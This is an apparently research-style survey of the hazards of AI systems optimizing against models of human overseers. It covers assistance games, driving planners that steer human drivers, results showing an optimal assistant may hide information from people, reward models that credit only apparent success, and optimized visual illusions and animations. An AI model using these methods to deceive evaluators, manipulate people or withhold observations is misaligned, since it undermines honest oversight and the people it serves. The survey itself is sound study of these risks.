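# Hazards of optimizing against an explicit cognitive model of the human overseer

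## Where assistance and value-learning schemes plan through a human model

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that must help a person without initially knowing what the person wants. The standard version comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behavior, assuming the person just does a task while the machine watches. The cooperative version makes both of them players in one game, so the person can teach and the machine can try things out.

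### The assistance game

There are two players, a human H and a robot R. At each step both see the state of the world s, each picks an action, and the next state follows from a probability distribution T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R). Both then collect the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameter θ encodes what the person cares about. Chance draws it once, from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees it, and it stays put for the whole game. The robot has to maximize the expected discounted sum

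E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

where the expectation runs over everything the robot doesn't know, θ included.

Since θ is hidden from it, the robot has to work from what the person does. After each human action it updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b_new(θ) ∝ b_old(θ) × P(a_H | s, θ)

The last factor is the human model, which gives the probability that a person with preferences θ would take this action in this state. What the robot learns about its own objective depends on this model.

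A small example in the paper shows how much depends on this factor. A person makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that, under the human model, people make two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is above 2/3. A robot that starts with every θ equally likely and sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It therefore makes 90 staples, which it estimates are worth 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. If the human model put the first threshold somewhere other than 1/3, the robot would infer a different range for θ from the same two staples.

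The person can also anticipate how the robot will respond to her choices. Take someone with θ = 0.49, who very slightly prefers staples. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects people to do what is best for them in the moment will respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, the robot will make the mixed batch, worth 50. In the optimal solution she does this whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach rather than just perform the task. Their experiments support this only in simulation, with demonstrations produced by an algorithm. Across 500 random reward settings in a grid-navigation task, the robot estimated the reward better from teaching demonstrations than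 from expert ones.

So the correct P(a_H | s, θ) depends on what the person thinks the robot will do with her action and on how competent the robot assumes she is. Most such human models are softmax-rational, meaning they give better actions higher probability, in proportion to exp(β × value). With β near zero, the robot expects random behavior and learns nothing from watching. With β very high, it expects perfect behavior, and many values of θ then predict the same path, so the robot can't distinguish them by observing that path. In the same grid task, the robot did best with an intermediate β.

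Solving the game exactly means computing a policy for both players at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard form of a planning problem in which a single agent cannot see part of the state. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). But designers cannot make a real person follow the policy computed for the human. In practice, they fix a human model in advance, and the machine computes its best reply to that model instead of to the person.

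### Learning from the model, or taking the score from it

A human model has two different uses, and the hazard depends on which one is involved. The notation in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the difference exact. Let f_true be a list of numbers giving how strongly each feature is present in an AI system's behavior, let f_believed be the list that a human evaluator believes, and let w be how much the evaluator likes each feature. The value of the behavior is then ⟨f_true, w⟩, the sum of the feature strengths weighted by liking, while the evaluator's verdict is ⟨f_believed, w⟩.

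The running example is a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand merely hovered between the camera and the ball, because they mistook this for a grasp. In those cases, the feature "ball grasped" had a true strength of 0 and a believed strength of 1.

In a *learn-from* design, the machine uses its model of the evaluator's beliefs to infer w from her verdict. She approved what she thought was a grasp, so the machine infers that she likes grasping. It then picks behavior by ⟨f_true, w⟩, and hovering gets no credit. In a *scored-by* design, the machine picks whatever behavior has the highest predicted verdict. The verdict exceeds the value by ⟨f_believed − f_true, w⟩, and any increase in this gap counts as improvement. The score rises by the same amount whether the hand grasps the ball or only appears to.

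The assistance game belongs to the learn-from family, and fixing θ before play begins protects it. The machine cannot change θ, so it gains nothing simply by changing the person's mind. It can affect its own belief about θ by provoking more or less informative behavior. But a Bayesian reasoner's expected future belief equals its present one, so the machine cannot expect any plan to shift its belief toward a more convenient θ.

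That protection depends on the human model being right. If it is wrong, the machine will confidently pursue a wrongly inferred reward. Only the scored-by design directly rewards changing the verdict, but a learn-from machine still has indirect reasons to influence people, because their actions change the state of the world and their reactions carry information. Those reasons are part of why some researchers would keep human models out of AI systems altogether.

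Schemes also differ in whether the person is still present. A model may *forecast* someone who then acts for herself, as when a planner predicts that a driver will brake, sees whether she does, and replans. Or it may *replace* her, as when a program that predicts approval grades millions of outputs that no person will ever look at. Forecasting errors can do serious harm, and on a road they can be fatal, but they become visible when the person acts. A replacement's errors stay hidden during the optimization, and a search that runs long enough will find any that raise the score. Forecasting still leaves an incentive to steer people, but each attempt is tested on a real person.

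### Cars that differentiate through the driver

Autonomous driving is the clearest case of literal gradient access, meaning that the planner can compute how a small change in its own action would change the human model's output, and can follow that gradient. Older planners forecast where other cars would go and stayed out of their way, which makes for timid driving. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) accounts for how other drivers respond to the car and lets the planner exploit those responses. The car and the human driver have separate rewards, R_R and R_H, which need not agree, so this is not an assistance game.

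The driver's reward is a weighted sum of a few features: distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to the other car. The weights came from inverse reinforcement learning on one person's driving in a simulator. The model then assumes that the driver knows the car's plan u_R for the next few moments and answers with whatever is best for her:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(u_R, u_H)

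The car in turn looks for the plan with the highest R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)). It follows the gradient, which by the chain rule is

dR_R/du_R = (∂R_R/∂u_H)(du_H*/du_R) + ∂R_R/∂u_R

Everything here is routine except du_H*/du_R, the change in the driver's best response per unit of change in the car's plan. There is no formula for u_H* itself, since it is the outcome of an optimization. But at the driver's optimum the slope ∂R_H/∂u_H is zero, and it has to remain zero as the car's plan shifts and the driver readjusts. Differentiating that condition gives

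du_H*/du_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The first factor measures how sharply the driver's reward falls off when she departs from her optimum. If it falls off gently, the inverse is large and a small nudge by the car produces a large predicted response. The second factor measures how much the car's action changes what she would like to do at the margin. In a one-dimensional example, let the driver's reward be −(u_H − v)² − k(u_H + u_R)², so that she wants to accelerate by v but also wants, with weight k, to avoid adding her push to the car's. The formula gives a response of −k/(1 + k). A driver with k = 9 gives way by 0.9 for each unit the car pushes, and a distracted one with k = 0.1 gives way by about 0.09. A planner that overestimates k can therefore push at a driver who will barely yield.

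In the experiments, the car first had an ordinary reward for speed and avoiding collisions. The researchers then added a term for some effect on the human driver, such as a penalty on the square of her speed. They did not program any maneuvers. The car cut in front of the driver to slow her down, straddled two lanes to move her sideways, and backed up a little at an intersection to get her to cross first. It also cut in front of her when it was only trying to reach its own destination sooner.

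Ten licensed drivers then encountered these plans in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Their squared speed was clearly lower when the car was optimizing to reduce it (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). They moved left or right according to which side the car's reward favored (F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001), and significantly more of them went first at the intersection when the car was trying to make them do so (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001). The effects found by optimizing against the human model therefore transferred to real people, but only partly. The recorded speeds moved a long way in the intended direction but did not match those of a simulated driver who behaved exactly as the model predicted. The model was crude, with a handful of features fitted to a single driver, yet plans based on it still changed how ten others drove.

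Researchers who built on this work were open about its effects on human drivers. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) notes that optimizing the car's reward can "implicitly *manipulate*" the human driver's actions, and then uses this effect to make traffic more efficient. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observes that such game-theoretic planners were making cars more aggressive, and proposes a courtesy term to counter this. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) traces the problem to the human model, which treats the driver as a pure follower who takes the car's future path as settled, accommodates it, and never tries to influence the car in return. A planner that assumes the driver will always give way will always rate pushing in as a good plan.

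Real drivers do not always give way, and they give way less often after a few encounters with the car. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) ran a planner of this type for 36 encounters per person, twelve each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car earned more reward the slower the human drove, with a penalty for crashes. Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing whether to yield or pass. Ten more drove with a wheel and pedals, after practicing until they reached expert scores so that later improvement would not just reflect better driving.

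The influence faded in both groups. Online participants passed the car more often in the last encounter than in the first (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001), except at the roundabout, where hardly anyone had yielded to begin with. In-person drivers covered significantly more road by the end in all three settings. Within twelve encounters per setting, they had learned to anticipate the car and get around it.

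Sagheb and colleagues also asked how a robot could keep its influence as people adapt. They proposed modeling the adaptation too, so that the planner accounts for how each maneuver changes the person's later behavior. In one simplified version, a drone that crossed paths with people walking through a room got extra reward for keeping them uncertain about its aims. It switched at random between pushing through and giving way early. Eleven people met it 25 times each, and it spent significantly less time backing off than a drone running the older planner (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). In a later simulated-driving study with 20 people, all the planners influenced drivers at first, but only the one with the full model of adaptation kept its influence. The fading therefore comes from using a static human model, and a planner that models people's adaptation can keep influencing them over at least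 a few dozen encounters.

### Two assistants that infer goals by inverse planning

The driving planners use the human model to elicit particular responses from people. Inverse-planning assistants use it to infer which goal would make a person's observed actions sensible, and then help with that goal.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant for situations where the instruction alone is ambiguous. For example, someone walking through a maze of locked doors says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. CLIPS models the speaker as a planner who has worked out a joint plan for both parties. For each possible goal, it computes such a plan, softmax-rational with an uncertain β. It then estimates how probable the person's steps are under that plan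 and uses a language model to estimate how probable the sentence is as a summary of part of the plan. CLIPS multiplies these probabilities for each candidate goal to get a posterior over goals, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost under that posterior. The goals are few enough to enumerate, and the method uses no gradients.

In any learn-from design, an assistant that applies Bayes' rule carelessly will treat its own past actions as evidence about the person's goal. If it has been standing still, it will infer that the goal doesn't require its help. CLIPS avoids this by treating the assistant's actions as interventions, which carry no evidence about what caused them. Without that correction, the assistant could shift its estimate of θ by acting, and the argument that it has nothing to gain from shifting the estimate would fail.

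Across 30 maze problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. Human judges who saw the same scenes averaged 0.67. The average was 0.55 for a version of CLIPS that used only language, 0.31 for a version that used only actions, and 0.29 for GPT-4V, a general vision-and-language model of the time. The rival methods' plans took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as those of CLIPS. The ordering was similar in 25 household tasks, where CLIPS averaged 0.63 and its single-channel versions averaged 0.37 and 0.25. CLIPS's guesses about goals correlated at 0.93 with the average human guess.

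The two kinds of result deserve different weight. The high correlation with judgments from one hundred people is good evidence that the model captures how onlookers interpret such scenes. But the assistant did not help any real people. The step counts used to measure helpfulness come from a simulated human who followed a joint plan to the true goal, much as the assistant's human model assumes people do, so they were bound to be flattering.

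Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied assistance games to a far larger problem and tested the result on people. In their game, a person builds a structure in Minecraft and the assistant has to help without being told what the structure is. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, too many to enumerate. AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind algorithm that combines tree search with a neural network to play board games. The network learns to predict the person's next actions and the hidden reward, and the search uses both predictions to plan under uncertainty about the goal. AssistanceZero outperformed both assistants trained by imitation and standard reinforcement learning without planning. It also significantly reduced the number of actions real participants needed to finish a building.

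The human model plays both roles in turn here. During training, a simulated builder replaces the person, and all of the optimization runs against that builder. Afterward, the assistant predicts what a real person will do, and that person can ignore or undo its help. The drop in the number of actions real participants took shows that habits the assistant learned with the simulated builder were useful to them on this task. It is weaker evidence about tasks where people can't see at a glance whether the work is done.

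### When a well-meaning assistant gains by hiding something

So far both players have seen the whole state of the world. When either sees only part of it, the assistant can affect what the person sees, and sharing the person's reward does not guarantee that the assistant will be open. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that in some of these games an optimal assistant has to interfere with the human's observations, and they distinguish several reasons for this.

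The first result holds even when the human is perfectly rational and the assistant has another action that does the same job without interfering. This does not contradict the classic decision-theory theorem that free information never hurts a rational chooser, because an act of interference can itself convey information. If the assistant blanks a display only when it has privately noticed a fault elsewhere, the human can infer the fault from the blank display. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference over whole policies instead of single actions, and the theorem carries over under that definition.

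Other cases depend on the human being less than ideal, and they show how an assistant uses its model of the human. One arises when the person decides by immediate outcomes alone. Suppose an assistant will order someone's lunches for a year and wants to know whether she prefers soup or sandwiches. Today the soup is cold. If she can see that, she takes the sandwich whichever she usually prefers, and the assistant learns nothing. If the assistant hides the temperature, she chooses by taste, and it learns her preference without asking her. She may have one bad lunch, but she gets a year of good ones. Emmons and colleagues show that the incentive to hide information disappears if the human plays optimally or can state her preferences directly.

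The last case comes from the softmax formula itself. A person with β = 1 has to choose between A and B, and A is better by either 2 points or 6, with equal chance. If the assistant hides the actual margin, she goes by the average of 4, picks A about 98.2 percent of the time, and comes out 3.93 points ahead of B on average. If she knows the margin, she picks A 99.8 percent of the time when it is 6 but only 88.1 percent when it is 2, and her average lead falls to 3.87. A is better either way, so knowing the margin doesn't change which option she should choose, but it makes her more likely to pick B by mistake when the margin is 2. An assistant that maximizes her true reward will therefore hide the margin from her.

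The gain here is 0.06 points, and it exists only if her mistakes follow the assumed curve. Somebody who reliably picks the better of two options gets 4 points whether or not the assistant hides the information, so hiding it doesn't help her. By its own calculation, the assistant is working in the person's interest in both cases. Its justification for hiding the information is an assumption about the shape of human error that modelers often choose because it is mathematically convenient.

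### What deployed systems contain

No one has systematically counted the human models in commercial AI systems, but at the end of 2026, explicit models, with separate terms for what a person believes, wants and plans, seem to remain mostly research tools. The assistants above worked in a maze, a simulated household and Minecraft, and the driving studies used simulators. No company behind a large chat assistant has published a description of a product that plans using an inverse-planning model of its user.

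Lang and Forré list ChatGPT, GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems whose developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback or a close variant. In the basic form of that method, people compare pairs of outputs, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the AI system trains to get high scores from that network. (Some variants, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate network and train on the comparisons themselves.) A reward model is a human model in the broad sense, since it predicts a person's verdict, and its only role is to supply the score in that person's place. It doesn't represent what the evaluators believed separately from what they approved of, so its output can't distinguish approval of a grasp from approval of something that only looked like one.

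The third common kind of human model is a language model that plays the user. Yao and colleagues (2024) built τ-bench, a test in which one language model acts as an airline or shop customer and another handles the request. The score depends on whether the company's database ends up in the right state, so pleasing the simulated customer does not itself raise the score. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, moved the simulated user into training. They simulate how the conversation might continue after a candidate reply and reward the reply according to how well the conversation turns out. This is much closer to planning through a human model, with a language model in place of the driving planner's weighted sum of features.

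The boundary between explicit and learned models is also blurring. CLIPS already uses a language model for the part of its human model that handles speech, and Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to represent what evaluators believe, so that a learn-from scheme could build on them. Optimizing against such a model doesn't require access to its gradients. A simulated user answers in words, so training can treat it as a black box, sampling many conversations and reinforcing whatever raised the score.

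## Illusions found by gradient descent through a model of perception

Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*, followed gradients through a model of what a person will see, whereas the driving planners used a model of what a person will do. They started from "The Dress", a 2015 photograph of a blue and black dress that roughly a third of viewers confidently describe as white and gold. That illusion was found by chance, and the researchers wanted to make such images on purpose.

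Their model of the viewer comes from a long line of work in cognitive science that treats vision as Bayesian inference. Many scenes can put the same image on the retina. A white sock under pink light and a pink sock under white light may look identical, so the viewer has to combine the image with prior beliefs about which scenes are common:

p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene)

Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision infers a scene from an image. Chandra and colleagues inverted the second step, going from a chosen mistaken belief to an image that would produce it, and called this "inverse inverse rendering". Vision is convenient for testing whether people make the same errors as a model of them, because anyone can look at the optimized image and report what they see.

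### The thermometer example

They introduce the method with a problem small enough to solve by hand. Summer highs in San Francisco average 70 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5. An old thermometer adds random error with a standard deviation of 2, and today it reads 100. Bayes' rule weights each source of information by one over its variance, so the best estimate of the true temperature is

(70/25 + 100/4) / (1/25 + 1/4) = 95.86

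A rational observer estimates that the high was about four degrees below the reading, because a true high of 100 would be six standard deviations above normal. The inverse inverse question is what the thermometer would have to read for her to estimate exactly 100 degrees. Each extra degree on the thermometer raises her estimate by only 25/29 of a degree (about 0.86), so it would have to read 104.8.

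A realistic model of vision has no such formula, so Chandra and colleagues also solved the problem in a way that would work for images. They defined a loss, (belief(m) − 100)², where m is the reading, and used gradient descent to adjust m. At m = 100 the slope is 2 × (95.86 − 100) × 0.86, or about −7.1, so with their step size of 0.1 the next reading is about 0.7 higher. After 100 steps, m had converged to 104.804.

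The observer in this example has the right prior and the right idea of the thermometer's error, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly. She would still end up with a false belief if someone set the dial to 104.8 on a cooler day, because her reasoning assumes that the weather and some random noise produced the reading. An optimizer that picks the reading breaks that assumption, so it can mislead even a perfectly rational person.

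### Differentiating through a belief

The human model here is a short program that draws a random scene from the viewer's prior and renders it as an image. A probabilistic programming language then infers which scenes probably caused an observed image. For most models it can do this only approximately, by drawing samples from the posterior.

Chandra and colleagues drew their samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which borrows from physics. Picture the probability distribution upside down, so that likely scenes lie at the bottom of a valley. The algorithm puts a particle in the valley, gives it a random kick, lets it roll for a fixed time, records where it is, and kicks it again. The particle spends more time near the bottom, so the recorded positions form a sample of probable scenes. For the thermometer, the height of the valley at temperature t is

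U(t) = (t − 70)²/50 + (m − t)²/8

and the force on the particle is the downhill slope,

−dU/dt = (70 − t)/25 + (m − t)/4

The force on the particle depends on the reading m. Raising m by one degree adds an upward pull of 1/4 at every moment, so with the same random kicks the particle ends up a little higher. The simulated roll is a long series of small arithmetic steps, and the chain rule can trace the effect of m through all of them. Averaging this effect over the samples gives the change in belief per unit change in m.

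A computer simulates the motion in finite steps, so the particle drifts slightly off its true path. Exact motion would conserve energy, as *Particle Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2025) explains, so the standard algorithm corrects the drift by accepting or rejecting each new position at random, with a probability that depends on the change in energy. This yes-or-no decision has no useful slope, since a tiny change in m either leaves it alone or flips it. So Chandra and colleagues left this step out and accepted a slight bias in the samples. For a reading of 100, their sampler put the belief at 95.96 instead of 95.86, but that gap doesn't measure the bias, because a thousand random draws would typically miss by about 0.06 anyway.

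Even a slight bias in the sampler deserves some care during optimization, because a search for extreme beliefs will favor inputs on which the sampler errs in the desired direction. Those inputs would be artifacts of the computation and would not reflect human psychology. Running the full algorithm on the finished images would expose them.

*Differentiating Metropolis-Hastings to Optimize Intractable Densities* (Arya, Seyer and colleagues, including Chandra, 2023) removed the need for the shortcut. The method keeps the accept-or-reject step and runs a second chain of samples beside the first, with one of those decisions reversed. The difference between the two chains, weighted by how quickly the probability of that decision changes, gives an unbiased estimate of the slope. Unlike the 2022 program, the method also works when the viewer has to choose between separate possibilities, as with the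 Rubin vase, which looks like either a vase or two faces. In the paper's small demonstration, an observer has to guess which of three overlapping groups a measurement came from, and the search takes about 100 steps to find the measurement that leaves her most uncertain. Arya and colleagues name images and videos as future work.

The other obstacle was memory. To apply the chain rule backward, a computer normally stores every intermediate value. The thermometer problem alone required 1,000 samples of 300 physics steps each, and in the image models every step includes rendering a picture. But this kind of simulated physics can also run in reverse, so the program can discard the intermediate values and recover them by sending the particle back along its path. With this change, each result took minutes on a single graphics card.

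### Erasers, tables and faces

The first application was an attempt to create new images like "The Dress". The modeled viewer sees pencil erasers of two colors under a single light. The viewer is assumed to expect light close to daylight, with a mean color temperature of 6,500 kelvin and a standard deviation of 1,000 kelvin, and to consider every eraser color equally likely. The optimizer adjusted the light and the erasers' true colors to push the inferred colors as far as possible from the true ones. An extra term kept the two colors distinct, which made the pictures more interesting.

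Chandra and colleagues ran this search from 30 random starting points, and most runs ended in one of three classes of image. They picked two images from each class by hand and showed these six to people online, mixed with control images that had scored poorly in the search. Participants chose the erasers' colors with a color picker, while a second display showed their choices under neutral light, and they rated their confidence. Of the 60 people recruited, 35 passed the attention checks. Their answers for the controls clustered around similar colors and differed a little in saturation. Their answers for the illusions varied widely in hue, and some of the people who disagreed rated their confidence at 7 out of 10 or higher.

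The optimizer searched for images that would fool one modeled viewer, and it found images that divide real viewers. Chandra and colleagues expected this because their model has a single set of prior beliefs about light, whereas people's beliefs differ. People who share the model's expectations should make its mistake, and the rest should see the true colors. The same image would then reveal a real blind spot in some people, meaning an error that they share with the model, but be an artifact for others, meaning that it misleads only the model. The study doesn't show how large each group was, because it measured how much the answers varied and did not count how many people named the wrong color that the model inferred.

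The second application was forced perspective, the trick behind tourist photographs of someone seeming to hold up a monument. The modeled viewer infers the positions and sizes of some tables from their corners, expecting ordinary sizes. The optimizer searched for a layout and camera angle that would make one table seem nearer than it was. In one result, two tables that stand far apart look stacked. Chandra and colleagues write that these images fool people too, but they report no study with participants, so the evidence is what readers see in the published pictures.

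For the third, they searched for a face whose expression seems to change when the light moves to the opposite side. They used an existing 3D face generator, which builds a face from one set of numbers for identity and another for expression. The optimizer adjusted the face and the light to maximize the squared difference between the expressions that the model inferred for the same face under the two lightings. About 10% of the 100 runs gave results that the researchers themselves found compelling. They 3D-printed the best three, and the effect also appeared when they shone a flashlight on the prints.

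### Why most of the faces failed

The most common problem with the other 90% was a mismatch between the model and people. In one respect the model was too good, recovering the correct expression under odd lighting more reliably than people do. Some faces would seem to a person to change expression while the model infers the same expression both times. The search gets no reward for moving toward such faces, so inspecting the optimizer's output will not reveal these blind spots in human perception.

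That explains why the search missed illusions it could have found, but not what was wrong with the faces it did return. If the model inferred a large change in expression and people saw none, the face is an artifact. If the search instead got stuck at a point where even the model inferred little change, it failed to find an illusion even for the model. Chandra and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of failure, so the share of artifacts is unknown.

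The face generator was biased because its data came mostly from European faces. A viewer who has seen a wider range of faces has different expectations about which features reflect identity and which reflect expression. This mismatch could produce errors of both kinds, and the paper gives no examples from which to classify them.

The third cause was that the rendering program ignored shadows, such as the one a real nose casts. Some of the faces stopped working as 3D prints because the print under a flashlight looked different from the image that the optimizer had tuned. Such a print counts as an artifact because it misleads the model and not the person. Preventing it would have required a more accurate simulation of how light falls on an object, not a better model of the viewer. Chandra and colleagues expected a model tuned to match people more closely to yield a higher share of working illusions.

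### How far the selection limits the evidence

Although the test images in the eraser study were hand-picked, they represent most of what the search produced if images within a class are much alike, because most of the runs fell into three classes and the test included two images from each. The participants were naive about the experiment. They also saw the controls on the same screens, so poor monitors or careless answering can't easily explain why the answers scattered mainly for the illusions. The study excluded 25 of 60 people, which is a lot, but this removed their answers to both kinds of image. The larger weakness is that the study only plots the colors participants chose for six illusions and three controls, without measuring how much the two groups of images differ.

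The evidence on faces is much thinner. The only judges were the people who had designed the search and knew what change to look for. Their 10% figure is an informal estimate, and the three prints were the best of a hundred attempts. The prints rule out a quirk of the computer display as the cause, and show that some optimized faces can fool at least a few people who know the trick.

A low success rate matters less if the machine can test its outputs on people. If it simply uses whatever its model of human perception scores highest, it succeeds only as often as those outputs fool real people, which for faces was around one in ten. If it can instead try its outputs on people and keep the ones that work, one in ten is enough. In the face study, the researchers made that selection by eye.

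*Inverse Inverse Graphics* (Chandra, 2023), a master's thesis that includes this work, argues for the stronger claim that the optimized images work on people because Bayesian models capture human intuitions better than typical neural networks do. A proper test would run the same search against both kinds of model and show the results to the same judges. The 2022 paper relies instead on earlier findings that adversarial images, which are optimized to make a neural network misclassify them, mostly fail to fool human viewers.

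*A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion* (Kemp, Xu and Cropper, 2026) used a Bayesian model to predict an illusion under conditions where nobody had reported it. In this illusion, people standing with their backs to a lighthouse see its beams as coming from a second lighthouse far in front of them. Kemp and colleagues argue that people in the dark rely on their prior beliefs about distance and so underestimate how far away the remote parts of the beam are. They took those priors from laser scans of 76 outdoor scenes. Then they moved a modeled observer away from a 30-meter lighthouse one meter at a time, until the far end of the beam seemed to sweep more slowly than the near end. That happened at 67 meters, whereas earlier reports of the illusion came from a kilometer away or more. A virtual reality experiment supported the prediction. The search didn't need gradients because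 it varied only distance. Other reasonable versions of the model put the threshold at 54 or 120 meters, so the existence of a threshold is a firmer prediction than its exact position.

### Searches through other models of vision

An optimizer can also produce illusions without representing a viewer's beliefs about a scene. Hirsch and Tal (2020), in *Color Visual Illusions*, trained a neural network on a large collection of photographs to estimate how common any 16 × 16 pixel patch is. They worked from a theory that an area's apparent brightness depends on how its actual brightness ranks among the values that usually occur in similar surroundings. A gray square on a bright background ranks low, so it looks dark.

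To strengthen an illusion in a photograph, they left the target area untouched and altered everything around it. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers z that follow a bell curve centered on zero. A single gradient step then changes each number:

z_new = z − η z exp(−z²/2)

A value of 1 becomes 0.64 with η = 0.6, which makes the patch more ordinary, and 1.49 with η = −0.8, which makes it more unusual. The network is reversible, so it can turn the new numbers back into pixels. When two copies of the photograph are altered, one each way, the target area is identical in both, but its color looks different.

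This gradient makes the surroundings more or less typical, and what people will see has to be predicted from the theory. It therefore gives less control than the method of Chandra and colleagues, which can target a particular false belief. Hirsch and Tal published example images without testing them on people, and described measuring the strength of generated illusions as a challenge for future work. They also warned that advertisers might use the technique to make a product look a color it isn't.

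Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *The Art of Deception*, using diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. When they ran such a model in reverse on a classic illusion, two identical gray squares drifted apart in brightness, in the same direction as for human viewers, though nobody had trained the model to imitate human vision. The researchers then used this drift as a stand-in for the viewer. While the model generated a new picture, gradient steps adjusted the picture so that identical patches would drift toward different values. Fifteen observers in a dim room looked at 40 of these pictures and 40 controls. They called the identical patches different 64% of the time in the optimized pictures and 13% of the time in the controls. The eraser and face studies report no comparable figure from independent observers.

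The eraser images did not control which viewers would see which colors. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried to control that as well. They generated handwritten digits on neural networks' boundary between two readings, such as 3 and 7, and used a diffusion model to keep the digits natural-looking. They tested 19,943 images on 246 people. For close to 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits, but often nearly everyone chose the same one. One network's uncertainty about an image was barely correlated with how much people disagreed about it (0.08), but further training on human answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

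They then recruited 18 people and tuned a separate copy of the network to each person, using 500 of that person's answers. They used these copies to generate images meant to make one member of a pair see one digit and the other member see another. Pairs split between the two digits about 3% more often on these images than on the untailored ones. When a pair did split, the share of cases in which each person saw the digit intended for them rose by about 12%. The gains are modest, but they came from a few hundred answers per person.

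Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, looked instead for differences between images that don't change a model's output. Their models of early vision average the brightness of an image, or the strength of its patterns, over windows that get larger away from the center of gaze. They used gradient descent to produce images whose pixels differed greatly from a photograph's but which gave the same model output. If people can see the difference, the match is an artifact of the model. The researchers varied the window size to find the largest at which people could no longer tell the images apart. This size was about a quarter as large for brightness as for pattern strength.

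The answer also depended on the test's design. People noticed smaller discrepancies when comparing an optimized image with the original photograph than when comparing two optimized images. When both images were optimized, people noticed more if the search had started from natural images instead of random noise. A model can therefore seem closer to human vision than it is if people see only one kind of optimized image, and the same caution applies to a test of six erasers.

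## Behavior optimized against a model of how people infer goals

The eraser and face images exploited the way people infer a scene from a picture. People also infer goals from movement. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a 90-second film of three simple shapes moving around, and nearly everyone who watches it describes the shapes as having desires and emotions.

In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) optimized against people's habit of inferring goals from actions. Their method, inverse inverse planning, chooses a character's actions so that a viewer who does inverse planning, as the CLIPS assistant does, reaches a chosen conclusion. They meant it as a tool for animators, who would specify what the audience should believe and let the computer choose the movements.

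### A robot, a piece of cheese and a viewer

Chandra and colleagues' main setting is a kitchen with a grid floor and two characters, a robot and an enchanted cube of cheese. The rules of this world and the observer model come from a 2009 study by Ullman and colleagues, who had checked the model against human judgments.

Each turn, a character moves one square or stays put. The cheese is weak, and its moves succeed only 60% of the time. The robot is strong enough to push both the cheese and a table that gets in the way. The possible destinations are two floor tiles, one pink and one green. A character receives a reward for sitting on the tile it wants and a small penalty for moving. The robot also receives the cheese's reward multiplied by a number ρ. If ρ is 1 or 3, the robot gains when the cheese succeeds, so it has a reason to help. If ρ is −1 or −3, it has a reason to hinder, and if ρ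 is 0, it is indifferent.

The modeled viewer sees the movements but not the goals. She considers two possible goals for the cheese, three for the robot (pink, green or neither) and five values of ρ, and she starts with all 30 combinations equally likely. She assumes the characters are softmax-rational with β = 2. After each move, she uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the combinations under which that move was good.

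Ordinary planning can do a poor job of showing that a robot is helpful. In one example, a robot with a positive ρ walks to the green tile and stays there, while the cheese reaches pink by itself. The robot has nothing to help with, so the viewer can't tell whether it cares. Chandra and colleagues instead searched for the animation σ with the highest value of

f_help(σ) = Σ_t P(ρ > 0 | σ_1:t)

where σ_1:t is the animation up to step t. The sum favors animations that convince the viewer early and keep her convinced. In the result, the cheese heads for pink, and the robot pushes it there and steps back.

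This objective doesn't require the robot to be helpful. This is a very pure scored-by design, because the script contains only positions and movements, with no value of ρ, and the score depends entirely on what the viewer believes ρ to be.

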